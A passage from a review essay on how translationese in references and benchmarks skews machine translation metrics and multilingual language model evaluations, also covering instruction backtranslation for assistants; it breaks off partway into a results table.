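With paraphrased references, every metric except TER agreed better with the human ratings. The paraphrases also corrected the ranking of the bitext-only, post-edited and back-translation systems described earlier. With the standard reference, the bitext-only system had the highest BLEU score, although raters scored it lowest. With the paraphrased reference, the three systems scored 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, in the same order as the human ratings.

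The matching phrases suggest why this works. In the output of Facebook's winning system, the most frequent four-token match with the standard references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. The most frequent matches with the paraphrases included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". A system matches "he said" by using a stock phrase in the same place as the translator, so matching a specific place or magnitude is better evidence that it conveyed the content.

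Adding more ordinary translations helps less than paraphrasing. With two standard references, BLEU's correlation with the raters was only 0.75, lower than with a single paraphrased reference. Translators tend to follow the source in similar ways, so a second translation adds less variety than one might expect.

Paraphrased references also have drawbacks. System translations share few matches with them, so scores are low and a few tenths of a point can decide a ranking. The winning system's score fell from 43.6 to 15.1. Raters also judged the paraphrases less accurate than the standard references (81.8 against 85.3), though part of that gap may come from the raters' suspected preference for translations that follow the source's word order.

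But some of the loss may be real. Läubli and colleagues found missing words in 69 of 150 sentences in a professional translation that an agency had edited heavily for fluency, compared with 37 in a less edited translation of the same text. Freitag and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting two paraphrases of each sentence and keeping the one that raters found more accurate. The resulting set had an accuracy rating of 89.1 and still ranked the three systems correctly, but it cost more than twice as much to make.

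### Building a system with paraphrased references

Developers also use test sets to choose between versions of a system, so a biased reference can affect what they build. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Freitag, Foster and colleagues rebuilt two versions of Facebook's winning English-to-German system from 2019. They chose design options for one version by BLEU with the standard references of the 2018 test, and for the other by BLEU with paraphrased references for the source-original half of that test. They then compared the two versions on natural English from the 2019 test.

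| Measure | Chosen with standard references | Chosen with paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard reference | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human quality rating (maximum 6) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Preferred for fluency | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The version raters preferred scored 5.2 points lower on standard BLEU, a loss that would normally rule it out. Only one linguist rated each sentence, but the comparison covered 1,000 sentences and the differences were highly significant.

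Standard and paraphrased references lead to different choices about individual steps, such as whether to add back-translation. On natural input, adding back-translation lowered BLEU by 2.9 points with the standard reference but raised it by 0.5 with a paraphrased one. On translated input, it raised standard BLEU by 7.5 points.

Combining the predictions of four models, a common way to improve BLEU, raised the score by 2.5 points with the standard reference but lowered it by 0.3 with the paraphrased one. The researchers suspect that combining models favours phrases they all agree on, which tend to be conventional. They left this step out of the version built with paraphrased references.

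This is the strongest evidence for paraphrasing, because it shows that the translations themselves improved. But it comes from one language pair, and from researchers at the company that developed the method.

### Separate scores for fluency

Paraphrasing takes skilled labour. A cheaper option is to keep BLEU and add a second score for how natural the output sounds. Edunov and colleagues propose using a language model's perplexity on the translations.

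The language model must not train on the same text that the developers used for back-translation. Otherwise, its scores would favour the back-translation system because both learned from the same sentences. The web-text models described earlier met this condition, and their scores agreed with the human ratings in all four directions.

Edunov and colleagues suggest using this score to separate systems with similar BLEU scores, but give no formula for combining it with BLEU. The language model is not given the source sentence, so a fluent mistranslation would score well. The Chinese-to-English experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that perplexity also depends on how many unfamiliar names a text contains.

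Later evidence partly supports using a language model's perplexity to detect translationese. *Lost in Literalism* used Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, to measure the perplexity of translations that experts had checked for translationese. Translations with higher perplexity tended to have more passages that the experts marked as unnatural. The relationship was clearer for English to Chinese than for German to English.

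The style tags of Riley and colleagues change the system's output rather than how it is scored. Their natural-style French scored about three BLEU points lower than their translated-style French, although raters did not find it worse. A system trained without tags scored 43.9 BLEU, between the two styles, but its adequacy rating of 4.51 was significantly lower than that of either style. Raters found the natural style more fluent than the untagged system's output in 31.9% of comparisons and less fluent in 26.6%.

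Riley and colleagues conclude that using a tag to request translationese raises BLEU but harms quality. This holds only relative to the natural-style output, since the translationese output was also rated more adequate than the output of the system without tags. The tags could still help check a metric for bias. The same system produces both styles with about the same adequacy, so a large difference in score would suggest that the metric favours one style.

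### Do learned metrics favour literal output?

Many researchers have replaced BLEU with neural metrics, which can recognise synonyms and changes of word order and so should depend less on the translator's exact words. The early ones still had much the same bias. In the English-to-German experiment by Edunov and colleagues, BERTScore on natural input was 0.849 for the bitext-only system and 0.843 with back-translation, although the raters preferred the system with back-translation. BERTScore scored back-translation clearly higher only where the reference was natural. BERTScore and YiSi-1 also correlated better with human ratings when the references were paraphrased, which points to the same bias.

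It is less clear whether newer metrics such as XCOMET favour literal output. They are trained on human ratings, which should lead them to score natural writing higher. But if raters do prefer translations that follow the source's word order, a metric trained on their ratings could score those translations higher instead. A direct test would need pairs of translations that differ in style but not in accuracy.

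These metrics also have a better-known problem. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that automatic rankings may favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to select one. Such systems have already optimised their output for the kind of score used to judge them. The official ranking therefore relies on human evaluation.

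Language models now do some of this selection. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a pool of candidate translations for each passage. LLM judges compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most votes becomes the final translation. If the judges tended to choose a certain style, the system would produce more of it, and an evaluation with similar judges would also score that style higher.

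### Harder texts and professional raters at WMT

The WMT competition continued to make its tests harder in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025) lists 30 language pairs, half of which had a human evaluation. The organisers used more complex source texts, selected passages for their difficulty and supplied whole documents of several paragraphs. The texts covered four or five domains, including news, short stories, social media and video transcripts.

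Professional annotators evaluated 60 systems, including 24 language models and online services that the organisers had added. For most language pairs, the annotators marked the faulty parts of each translation and then gave it an overall score. For two pairs, they used a more detailed method that classifies each error by type and severity. Neither method depends on how closely the output matches a reference.

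The 2026 competition had 23 translation directions. Its findings paper, listed in *Hy-MT3* (2026), is subtitled "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", so human evaluation evidently remained central.

### FLORES and translation into English

Tests for smaller languages have changed less. Many rely on FLORES, a collection of English sentences that people translated into about 200 languages, or on its current version, FLORES+. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) uses the English sentences as a sample of native English and lists their sources as Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks.

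FLORES is a source-original test only for translation out of English. For translation between two other languages, both sides are translations. For translation into English, the input is a translation and the reference is natural, as in the target-original half of the old WMT tests, where back-translation had its largest BLEU gains. FLORES could therefore overstate the BLEU gain from back-translation in this direction, but the studies that scored source-original and target-original text separately used WMT tests, so they don't show by how much.

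Researchers often have no alternative to translated test sets. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) uses only FLORES+ because no other translation benchmark includes Esperanto. The paper acknowledges that translation from English may bias the results and adds several other metrics and a human evaluation. The human evaluation is small, with 100 samples and one annotator for each direction.

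*Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) reports more serious problems with FLORES+. Its annotators checked the translations in four languages and found their quality below the benchmark's stated standard. They also found many English sentences so specialised or culturally specific that they were hard to translate naturally.

The same study tested translation systems for Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. Meta's pretrained NLLB models did best on FLORES+ but poorly on stories and conversations. Models trained further on text from the community did better on these but worse on FLORES+. A developer who used only FLORES+ would have kept the model that was worse on everyday language. Translationese may not be the main reason for the difference, since stories and conversations also differ in subject and vocabulary from the encyclopedic and news text in FLORES+.

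### Translationese in the output of language models

*Lost in Literalism* tested whether large language models, which learn from vast amounts of natural text, write natural translations. Five models translated 200 English documents and 100 German ones taken from news sites, Wikipedia, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Quora. Two of the models also translated them with alternative prompts. Three expert translators marked every passage that followed the source too closely to sound natural.

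The study counted a translation as having significant translationese if the marked passages made up more than a fifth of it. On average, 45.0% of the English-to-Chinese translations and 51.1% of the German-to-English ones passed that threshold. For English to Chinese, the rate reached 76.0% for Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, and was 36.0% for ALMA-13B, a specialised translation model. One model translated the German "mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen" as "gain more quality of life", where "improve the quality of life" would be more natural.

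Asking for a natural style in the prompt did not reliably help, and in one comparison GPT-4's translationese rate rose from 50% to 53%. Asking the model to translate first and then polish its own translation worked much better. This reduced GPT-4's rate from 43% to 25%, so the model could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked only to translate. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones.

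*Lost in Literalism* attributes much of the problem to the examples used to fine-tune models for translation. The experts checked 500 examples from ALMA's training data and found significant translationese in 40.4% of the English-to-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-to-English ones. These rates are not far below those in the models' own output, though the comparison is rough because the training examples are short and the outputs are whole documents. The training examples came largely from earlier WMT test sets and FLORES, so models learned from the same kind of translated references that had distorted the BLEU scores.

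## Does translated training data look better on translated benchmarks?

Translated training data looks better on translated benchmarks for at least one task, natural language inference, where it raised scores on translated tests by two to five points but gave no clear gain on a test written natively. The results for language models are less consistent. Translated training data often matches native data on translated benchmarks and does worse on native ones, but the subject matter of the questions can explain as much of this difference as translation style can.

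A translated benchmark can differ from a native one in three ways, and many studies change more than one of them at once:

- **Style.** The wording is translationese, which should mainly help models that trained on similar text.
- **Errors.** A mistranslated question may no longer have a correct answer, which lowers every model's score. It may also give the answer away, which raises scores.
- **Content.** A test first written in English still asks about American law or history after translation, which favours models that know more about English-speaking countries.

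### Translating the two halves of a pair separately

In natural language inference, a model classifies a pair of sentences by whether the first (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). XNLI, a widely used multilingual test, consists of 7,500 English pairs that professional translators translated into 14 other languages. They translated the premises and hypotheses independently, so nothing kept their wording consistent.

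Suppose the premise is "The doctor bought a new car last week" and the hypothesis is "The doctor bought a car". The premise entails the hypothesis and contains all five of its words. One translator might translate the premise as "El médico compró un coche nuevo la semana pasada", and another might translate the hypothesis as "El doctor compró un auto". Both translations are correct, but the Spanish premise contains only three of the hypothesis's five words.

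This matters because inference models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) tested the effect of giving the training data the same inconsistencies as the test data. They machine-translated the English training pairs into Spanish or Finnish and back, again translating premise and hypothesis separately. The example might come back as "The physician bought a new car last week" and "The doctor bought a car", still labelled as entailment. The number of training examples stayed the same, so extra data cannot explain any gain.

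The table gives average accuracy over the 15 languages of XNLI's development set. RoBERTa is an English model, so it has to be evaluated on English text. XLM-R is multilingual and can also be evaluated on text in each language.

| Model and test | Original English training data | Round trip through Spanish | Round trip through Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, test machine-translated into English | 77.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
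| XLM-R, test machine-translated into English | 77.9 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| XLM-R, test in each language | 81.0 | 83.1 | 83.2 |

When tested on machine-translated English, XLM-R scored 80.5 after training on pairs machine-translated into Finnish, but only 77.9 after training on original English. The mismatch between original and translated text lowered the score more than the mismatch between languages did.

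The models' answers support the explanation based on word overlap. A third of the pairs are entailments, but after training on original English, XLM-R chose entailment for only 27.0% of the pairs in the other languages and neutral for 37.8%. After training on English that had been translated into Finnish and back, it chose entailment for 33.1% and neutral for 32.9%. Artetxe and colleagues then adjusted each model so that it gave the three answers in the right proportions. This cut the advantage of round-trip training for RoBERTa from 4.6 points to 2.2, so the bias against entailment accounts for about half of the advantage.

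Despite the higher XNLI score, results on a separate set of English stress tests were mixed. Training on data translated into Finnish and back raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.9 to 80.6 on pairs with misleading word overlap, but lowered it from 72.9 to 56.6 on antonyms and from 65.7 to 57.2 on numerical reasoning.

### The same comparison on a native test

Artetxe and colleagues also needed a test that nobody had translated. They took sentences from five Spanish websites and had native speakers write hypotheses for them, which gave 2,490 pairs. Professional translators then translated the new test into English. XLM-R scored as follows.

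| Test | Original English training data | Round trip through Spanish | Round trip through Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, original English | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| XNLI, translated into Spanish | 85.5 | 87.1 | 86.5 |
| New test, original Spanish | 81.0 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| New test, translated into English | 77.5 | 78.6 | 78.8 |

Round-trip training raised scores on both translated tests but made little difference or slightly lowered the score on the two original ones. The last two rows are the most informative because they contain the same pairs. Translating those pairs was enough to produce a gain of more than a point, so subject matter cannot explain the gain.

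As with training direction in machine translation, scores rise when the training data resembles the test, but here the resemblance is partly that translation has removed wording the two sentences in each example shared. The effect was much weaker in question answering, where the translators had seen the question and the relevant text together. Training on round-trip translations raised RoBERTa's score on one question-answering test from 61.8 to 62.4, and XLM-R showed no clear improvement on the same test in the languages from which it had been translated. Artetxe and colleagues therefore recommend translating whole documents or writing the test separately in each language.

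*XNLIeu* (2024) applied a similar check to Basque. Models trained on data translated into Basque did better than models trained on English, on both a translated test and a native one. The advantage was about two percentage points smaller on the native test, so testing on translations explained only part of the advantage.

### When one model family writes the training data and the test

Training and test data match more closely when the same translator produces both. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek using worked solutions written by commercial language models. They tested the trained models on school mathematics problems translated from English. People had translated 250 of the problems, and a model from the family that wrote the training data had translated the other 1,095.

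| Model | Human-translated problems | Machine-translated problems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95.6% | 90.7% |
| Trained on Greek reasoning | 93.6% | 95.3% |
| Trained on a subset of the same data | 94.0% | 95.1% |

The base model came first on the human translations and last on the machine translations. Translation errors alone would not explain this, because they should have lowered the trained models' scores too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that training had adapted those models to the translator's style of Greek, an advantage that a search for leaked test questions would not detect.

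However, the two sets contain different problems, and the base model leads on the human translations by only four or five answers, so the reversal in the ranking is weak evidence. The base model's drop of almost five points, which the trained models did not share, is harder to explain by chance.

Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, report a larger gap between translated and native tests in Hebrew. They built an inference test from existing Hebrew datasets, for example by turning a question and its answer into a statement that the accompanying passage supports. They then trained six language models on 15,000 inference examples translated from English. On a translated inference test, the models' average score rose by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the native tests, the three weaker models gained between 0.01 and 0.19, while the three stronger ones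 lost between 0.26 and 0.29.

Translation may not be the main cause. The stronger models labeled 2% to 3% of the neutral native pairs as contradictions before training and 59% to 75% after. The new test makes its neutral pairs by matching a premise with a similar sentence from another document. In the English data behind the translated set, people wrote a neutral hypothesis for each premise, so the models may have learned a different idea of what counts as neutral. Training on a second translated Hebrew dataset also slightly lowered the average score on the first, which suggests that such differences can matter even when both sets are translations.

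### Native and translated instructions

Instruction tuning turns a general language model into an assistant by training it on requests paired with suitable answers. In languages other than English, many of these examples are translations. In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether translated examples work as well as those people write in their own language.

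The researchers tuned eight base models in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, one language at a time. The native examples came from Aya, a volunteer project, which supplied 3,854 in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese. For the translated sets, they drew equal numbers of English Aya examples and translated them with either Google Translate or Cohere's language model Command R.

The table shows averages of the published results for the four models with at least 7 billion parameters. The open-ended scores run from 50 to 250 and the others from 0 to 100.

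| Benchmark | How it was made | Native instructions | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | native | 58.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| TyDi QA (Russian questions about articles) | native | 33.3 | 32.6 | 28.9 |
| XQuAD (finding answers in a text) | translated | 29.8 | 22.3 | 21.0 |
| Open-ended questions | translated | 194.9 | 141.6 | 138.9 |
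| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | translated | 49.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | translated | 33.9 | 32.5 | 34.5 |

Native instructions had their largest lead on XQuAD and the open-ended questions, although both tests were translated. If a match in style decided these results, translated instructions should have done best there. The model has to write its answers in words on these two tests, while it only picks an option in MMLU and works out a number in MGSM. A developer who used only MMLU and MGSM would have concluded that native instructions were hardly worth collecting.

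The open-ended result is less certain than the XQuAD one. It covers 50 questions per language, and GPT-4-Turbo gave the scores. The large lead disappeared when Command R+ was the judge or when the questions were written natively.

Chen and colleagues also tried to separate content from the flaws that translation adds. They translated the native examples into English and back, which kept the native content but introduced translation style and errors. On CMMLU, the same four models averaged 58.0 with native instructions, 56.9 with the round-trip versions and 55.5 with instructions translated from English. Slightly more than half of the gap came from the content. The content's true share may be larger, because the round-trip versions went through translation twice. Results on TyDi QA were mixed. The round-trip versions were ahead in six of ten comparisons, but the Russian models had only 423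 training examples.

The gap also depends on how strongly tuning changes the model. With a learning rate one hundred times lower, native instructions beat translated ones by less than one point even on XQuAD, where the paper describes the gap as always large. Lowering the rate is not an easy remedy, because it also reduced the two Qwen models' TyDi QA scores with native instructions from 37.0 and 34.4 to 22.4 and 24.8. The gap probably closed because the models had learned little from either kind of data.

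### Pre-training on translated web text

Translated text can also replace native text in pre-training, when a model learns a language from a very large collection of documents. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English web text into 36 languages. They trained models of about 2 billion parameters on these translations and compared them with models trained on ordinary web text in the target language.

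On standard benchmarks in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations reached the native models' final score after about 28 billion tokens. After 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher. Many of these benchmarks are themselves translations from English.

The results were different in Norwegian, where models trained on native text led throughout training at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. But the models trained on translations did better later in training on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests of common sense and science.

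This pattern fits a match between training and test data, but the overall gain could have another cause. The English source text had passed a strict quality filter, so it may have been better than the native web text. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they trained each model only once. Scores on the broadcaster's quizzes also mainly reflect content, since even well-translated English web pages contain little about Norway.

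In blind comparisons of fluency, people chose the native-trained model's output more often in five of six languages, all but Norwegian Bokmål. The researchers treat this as preliminary because half of the 482 judgements were for Swedish. But as with BLEU, the model with the higher benchmark score did not produce more natural writing.

### Rankings and human preferences

A translated test can still be useful if it ranks models in the right order. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models by their scores on machine-translated MMLU and on native benchmarks in five Nordic and Baltic languages, then measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau.

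| Native benchmark | Agreement with translated MMLU | Models shared in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 3 |
| Estonian exam questions from a smaller collection | 0.72 | 3 |
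| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3 |

For most of these benchmarks, the translated test ranked models much as the native one did. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so Thellmann and colleagues also checked whether the translated score helped predict the native one after accounting for a model's size and its score on a reading test. The translated score clearly helped for four benchmarks and helped less reliably for two others, but it added nothing significant for facts about Sweden.

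The two Swedish figures, 0.89 and 0.51, come from the same translated test, so its style and errors cannot explain the difference between them. Local content is a likely reason, since MMLU does not cover Swedish personalities and events. But the Swedish facts test is also the only one in which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and the study's results cannot separate the effect of content from that of answer format.

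How well a benchmark matches human preferences also depends heavily on what it covers. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared benchmark rankings of 30 models with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. For Chinese, the rank correlation was 0.682 for the native CMMLU, 0.473 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.487 for a version with human translations. They conclude that localised benchmarks are crucial.

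Their other results suggest that conclusion is too broad. In Chinese, the correlation was 0.818 for ARC, a translated science test, and 0.855 for MGSM, a translated mathematics test. Both are higher than the correlation for CMMLU, the only native benchmark in the comparison. The subject of a test therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it was translated.

Native tests can also fail to measure what users value. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that model rankings on both translated benchmarks and INCLUDE, a collection of native exam questions, differed from rankings based on users' votes. Versions of a model that reason at length before answering scored far higher on these tests than versions that don't, but users didn't favor them by a similar margin. The paper attributes this to the tests measuring reasoning and factual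 recall more than command of a language.

### Changing the wording or correcting the errors

The best way to isolate the effect of style is to reword the same questions. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) had a language model rewrite 119 questions from the Chinese translation of MMLU in more natural Chinese. Accuracy across five models rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +7.1. Translated wording therefore shows no sign of inflating scores here, and may even make the questions slightly harder.

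They also report a gain of 10.3 points on questions with strong traces of translation and a loss of 1.5 points on questions with few. This contrast is weaker than it looks because of how they grouped the questions. In the first group, three models had all answered the English version correctly, but at least one had got the Chinese version wrong. In the second, all three had answered correctly in both languages. Asking the questions again, without any change to the models, would tend to raise scores in the first group and lower them in the second.

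In a separate comparison, two of the three Chinese models scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on translated MMLU than on native Chinese exam questions, while three OpenAI models scored about the same on both. The two tests contain different questions, so the gaps could reflect the Chinese models' knowledge of Chinese subjects as much as their handling of translated wording.

Translation errors in a benchmark usually lower models' scores. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, linked these errors to measurable drops in accuracy, even after allowing for flaws in the English original and for whether a model had answered the English version correctly. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) found that better translations raised the scores of several mid-sized models on every benchmark it studied.

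The largest improvement was on Winogrande, a test in which models work out which of two things a sentence refers to. Its earlier translations sometimes revealed the answer through grammatical gender. In English, the grammar of "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small" doesn't show which object is too small. In Romanian, the adjective "mică" ("small") is feminine, so it can only describe the suitcase. This fault makes a question easier, while others, such as a lost connection between the question and its answer options, make it harder. Scores rose when the researchers fixed both kinds, so the faults that made questions harder must have had the larger effect overall.

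Good machine translation often does little harm. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model's scores on the human-translated and machine-translated versions of MMLU differed by at most 1.2 points in Spanish or Chinese. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a machine-translated test with a human-corrected version and found little change in how the models compared. These comparisons measure only the effects of translation errors and style, because both versions of each test contain the same questions.

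## How does instruction backtranslation apply the method to assistants?

In instruction backtranslation, a language model is given text that people wrote for the web and writes an instruction that the text could answer. An assistant then learns to produce the human text in response to the generated instruction, so the natural text is on the output side, as in back-translation. In the first large test, both an LLM judge and human raters preferred the resulting assistant to comparable open models. This result depended on a selection step that favoured web texts resembling an assistant's answers. Rewriting the texts with another model further raised judged quality on one test but did not improve accuracy on standard tasks.

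### From web page to training pair

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues took both the idea and the name from machine translation. They started with LLaMA, a family of Meta language models that had not been trained as assistants.

1. They chose 3,200 requests with human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, as seed data. They used only English answers that annotators had ranked highest.
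2. They trained a backward model on these pairs in reverse, so that it produced a request when given an answer.
3. The backward model wrote an instruction for each of about 502,000 passages from ClueWeb, a collection of web pages. A passage was the text under one heading, 600 to 3,000 characters long.
4. They trained a first assistant on the seed data in the normal direction. It rated each new pair from 1 to 5, and they kept the pairs with the highest ratings.
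5. They trained a second assistant on the seed data plus the selected pairs, had it rate all the candidates again, and trained the final assistant on the new selection and the seed data.

The final selection contained 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the candidates. For a passage on a jewellery website describing the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, the backward model generated the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." Other pairs fitted less well. For a sports coaching business's advertisement, the model generated a request from the owner for advice on what to include in materials for parents. The advertisement might serve as such material, but it does not give the advice requested.

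### AlpacaEval and the human ratings

Li and colleagues tested the final assistant, Humpback, mainly on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts that include questions, writing tasks and requests for advice. In the version they used, GPT-4 compared Humpback's answer to each prompt with one from a baseline model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 chose Humpback's answer, so 50% means that the two models did equally well.

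| Model | Main training data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 hand-picked examples | 62.7% |
| Guanaco 65B | 9,000 Open Assistant examples | 71.8% |
| Humpback 65B | 3,200 Open Assistant examples and selected web text | 83.7% |
| Humpback 70B | the same, with the newer LLaMA 2 | 87.9% |
| LLaMA 2 Chat 70B | 1.4 million human annotations | 92.7% |

Guanaco is the most useful comparison because its data came from the same source as Humpback's seed data. Humpback's win rate was 12 points higher with about a third as many human-written examples.

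For the human evaluation, Li and colleagues selected 29 crowd workers from 1,000 applicants. The workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or said that neither was significantly better. They preferred Humpback to LIMA, Guanaco, Falcon-Instruct, text-davinci-003 and Anthropic's Claude. These preferences roughly matched GPT-4's, although Claude's win rate on AlpacaEval, 88.4%, was higher than Humpback 65B's.

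Workers were asked which answer satisfied their need, and neither they nor GPT-4 had a correct answer to check against. This matters because one of the published improvements is still a wrong answer. The question asks for the average speed of a man who jogs twice around a three-mile course, taking 20 minutes and then 25. The assistant trained only on seed data counted one lap and answered 4 miles per hour. With the web data added, it correctly counted six miles in 45 minutes but answered 13.33 miles per hour instead of 8.

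Adding the web data turned a failure against the baseline into a success on 41 of 251 requests. Of these, 30 asked for information or advice, and only three required reasoning.

Li and colleagues also measured accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Humpback 65B outscored the original LLaMA 65B on five, including MMLU, where the score rose from 54.8 to 59.0. But the original model scored 63.4 on MMLU when its prompt included five worked examples, so Humpback may have learned more about how to respond to questions than about new facts. Li and colleagues did not report these scores for an assistant trained on the seed data alone, so the results don't show how much the web text contributed.

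### Selecting texts that sound like an assistant

When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that had not been selected by rating, its win rate did not rise as they added more data, and in some runs it fell. With selected pairs, the win rate kept rising. The selected web data alone did no better than the same amount of seed data, but the two together did much better than the seed data alone.

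The assistants' ratings were rough. One researcher labelled 250 pairs and judged a fifth of them good. The first assistant found only 9% of the good pairs, and 44% of its choices were good. The second found 44% of the good pairs, and 52% of its choices were good. GPT-4 did far better, finding 92% of the good pairs, and 88% of its choices were good. But models trained on 100 pairs from each selection had similar win rates, between 35.7% and 41.0%, with standard errors of about three points.

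The rating instructions also rewarded a particular style. They assigned a 3 to a complete and helpful answer that read like an excerpt from a blog post or web page, and only a 1 to one that looked like a forum reply. A 4 or 5 required text that read as if an AI assistant had written it, with a clear structure and a helpful tone. The step therefore removed some good human writing along with useless text such as menus and advertising. Back-translation has no equivalent step, because an ordinary sentence in the target language is already the kind of output a translation system should produce.

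### The two methods term by term

| Machine translation | Assistants |
|---|---|
| source sentence | instruction |
| target sentence | answer |
| human-translated pairs | seed requests with human-written answers |
| ordinary target-language text | web text |
| reverse translation system | backward model |
| synthetic source sentence | generated instruction |
| forward translation | training on model-written answers |

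Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, make the correspondence explicit by treating questions and answers as two languages. If a is a human-written answer and q̂ is the question that the backward model generates for it, the assistant trains to minimise

L = average of −log p(a | q̂)

This means making each human answer as probable as possible given its generated question. The same formula describes back-translation if a is a target sentence and q̂ is its machine translation.

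Two common methods of creating training data are analogous to forward translation. In Self-Instruct, a language model uses a few example tasks to write new ones, along with the answers. In distillation, a stronger model answers the requests. In both cases the assistant learns to imitate a model's writing. By analogy with translation, instruction backtranslation should therefore lead to more natural-sounding answers, while the other two methods should lead to answers that sound like a model's.

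Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested part of this prediction. They took about 15,000 requests with human-written answers and had language models answer the same requests. The models' answers were about three times as long and less varied in wording. Schaffelder and Gatt then trained Llama 3.1 8B, which was already an assistant, on each set of answers and measured the original model's perplexity on what each new version wrote. The average perplexity was 1.30 before this training, 2.68 after training on human answers, 1.38 after training on answers from several models, and 1.26 after training on Llama's own answers. Training on human answers therefore made the model's writing less typical of a model, as the comparison predicts.

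However, people wrote that dataset's answers in response to the requests. Web text filtered for assistant style may have a weaker effect. Li and colleagues did not measure how natural Humpback's writing was, and its published answers read much like those of other chatbots. When asked for science fiction books, the assistant trained on seed data listed ten titles, while Humpback added a description of each one and wished the reader happy reading.

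The two methods also differ in how closely the source and target match. A translation has to keep the meaning of its source, but thousands of texts could answer the same instruction, and most web pages were not written as answers to anything. *HSS-Synth* (2026) describes a check for poor matches. A language model answers the generated instruction without seeing the original text, and the pair stays in the training data only if the new answer agrees with that text. This should remove pairs like the coaching advertisement, but it may also remove texts with information the model lacks, and supplying such information is one of the best reasons to use human writing.

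### System prompts as tags

Li and colleagues also adapted tagged back-translation, citing Caswell and colleagues. They added the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." to every seed example and "Answer with knowledge from web search." to every web example.

The assistant trained with these sentences had a win rate of 66.5% when its prompt contained both, although they had never appeared together in training. Its win rate was 62.7% with only the seed sentence and the same with neither. An assistant trained and prompted without the sentences had a win rate of 60.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain.

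Adding the tag to natural input lowered BLEU in translation, but AlpacaEval has no translated reference against which a change of style would lower the score. A translation tag is also an arbitrary symbol that the system has to learn from scratch, while a pretrained language model can already interpret a tag written as a sentence asking for an assistant's style or for knowledge from the web.

### Rewriting the web text

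In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) added a step in which a language model rewrites each web text. They took passages from Dolma, an open collection of web documents, generated an instruction for each one and selected pairs by rating as before. They then had Llama-2-70B-chat, an existing assistant, write an improved answer from the instruction and the passage. They prompted it to copy text where possible and try not to add facts, but also to write as an AI assistant would, in an engaging and insightful way.

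In translation terms, rewriting the selected texts makes the target partly synthetic. The German post-editor described earlier turned machine output into more natural text and lost BLEU points. Here, a model makes human text more like machine output, which, with 12,800 pairs, raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 71.7% to 74.4%.

The table gives results for 70-billion-parameter models. AlpacaEval 2 uses a stronger baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and adjusts the win rate for answer length. The last column is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and MMLU.

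| Training answers | Pairs | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval 2, judged by Claude 3 Opus | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
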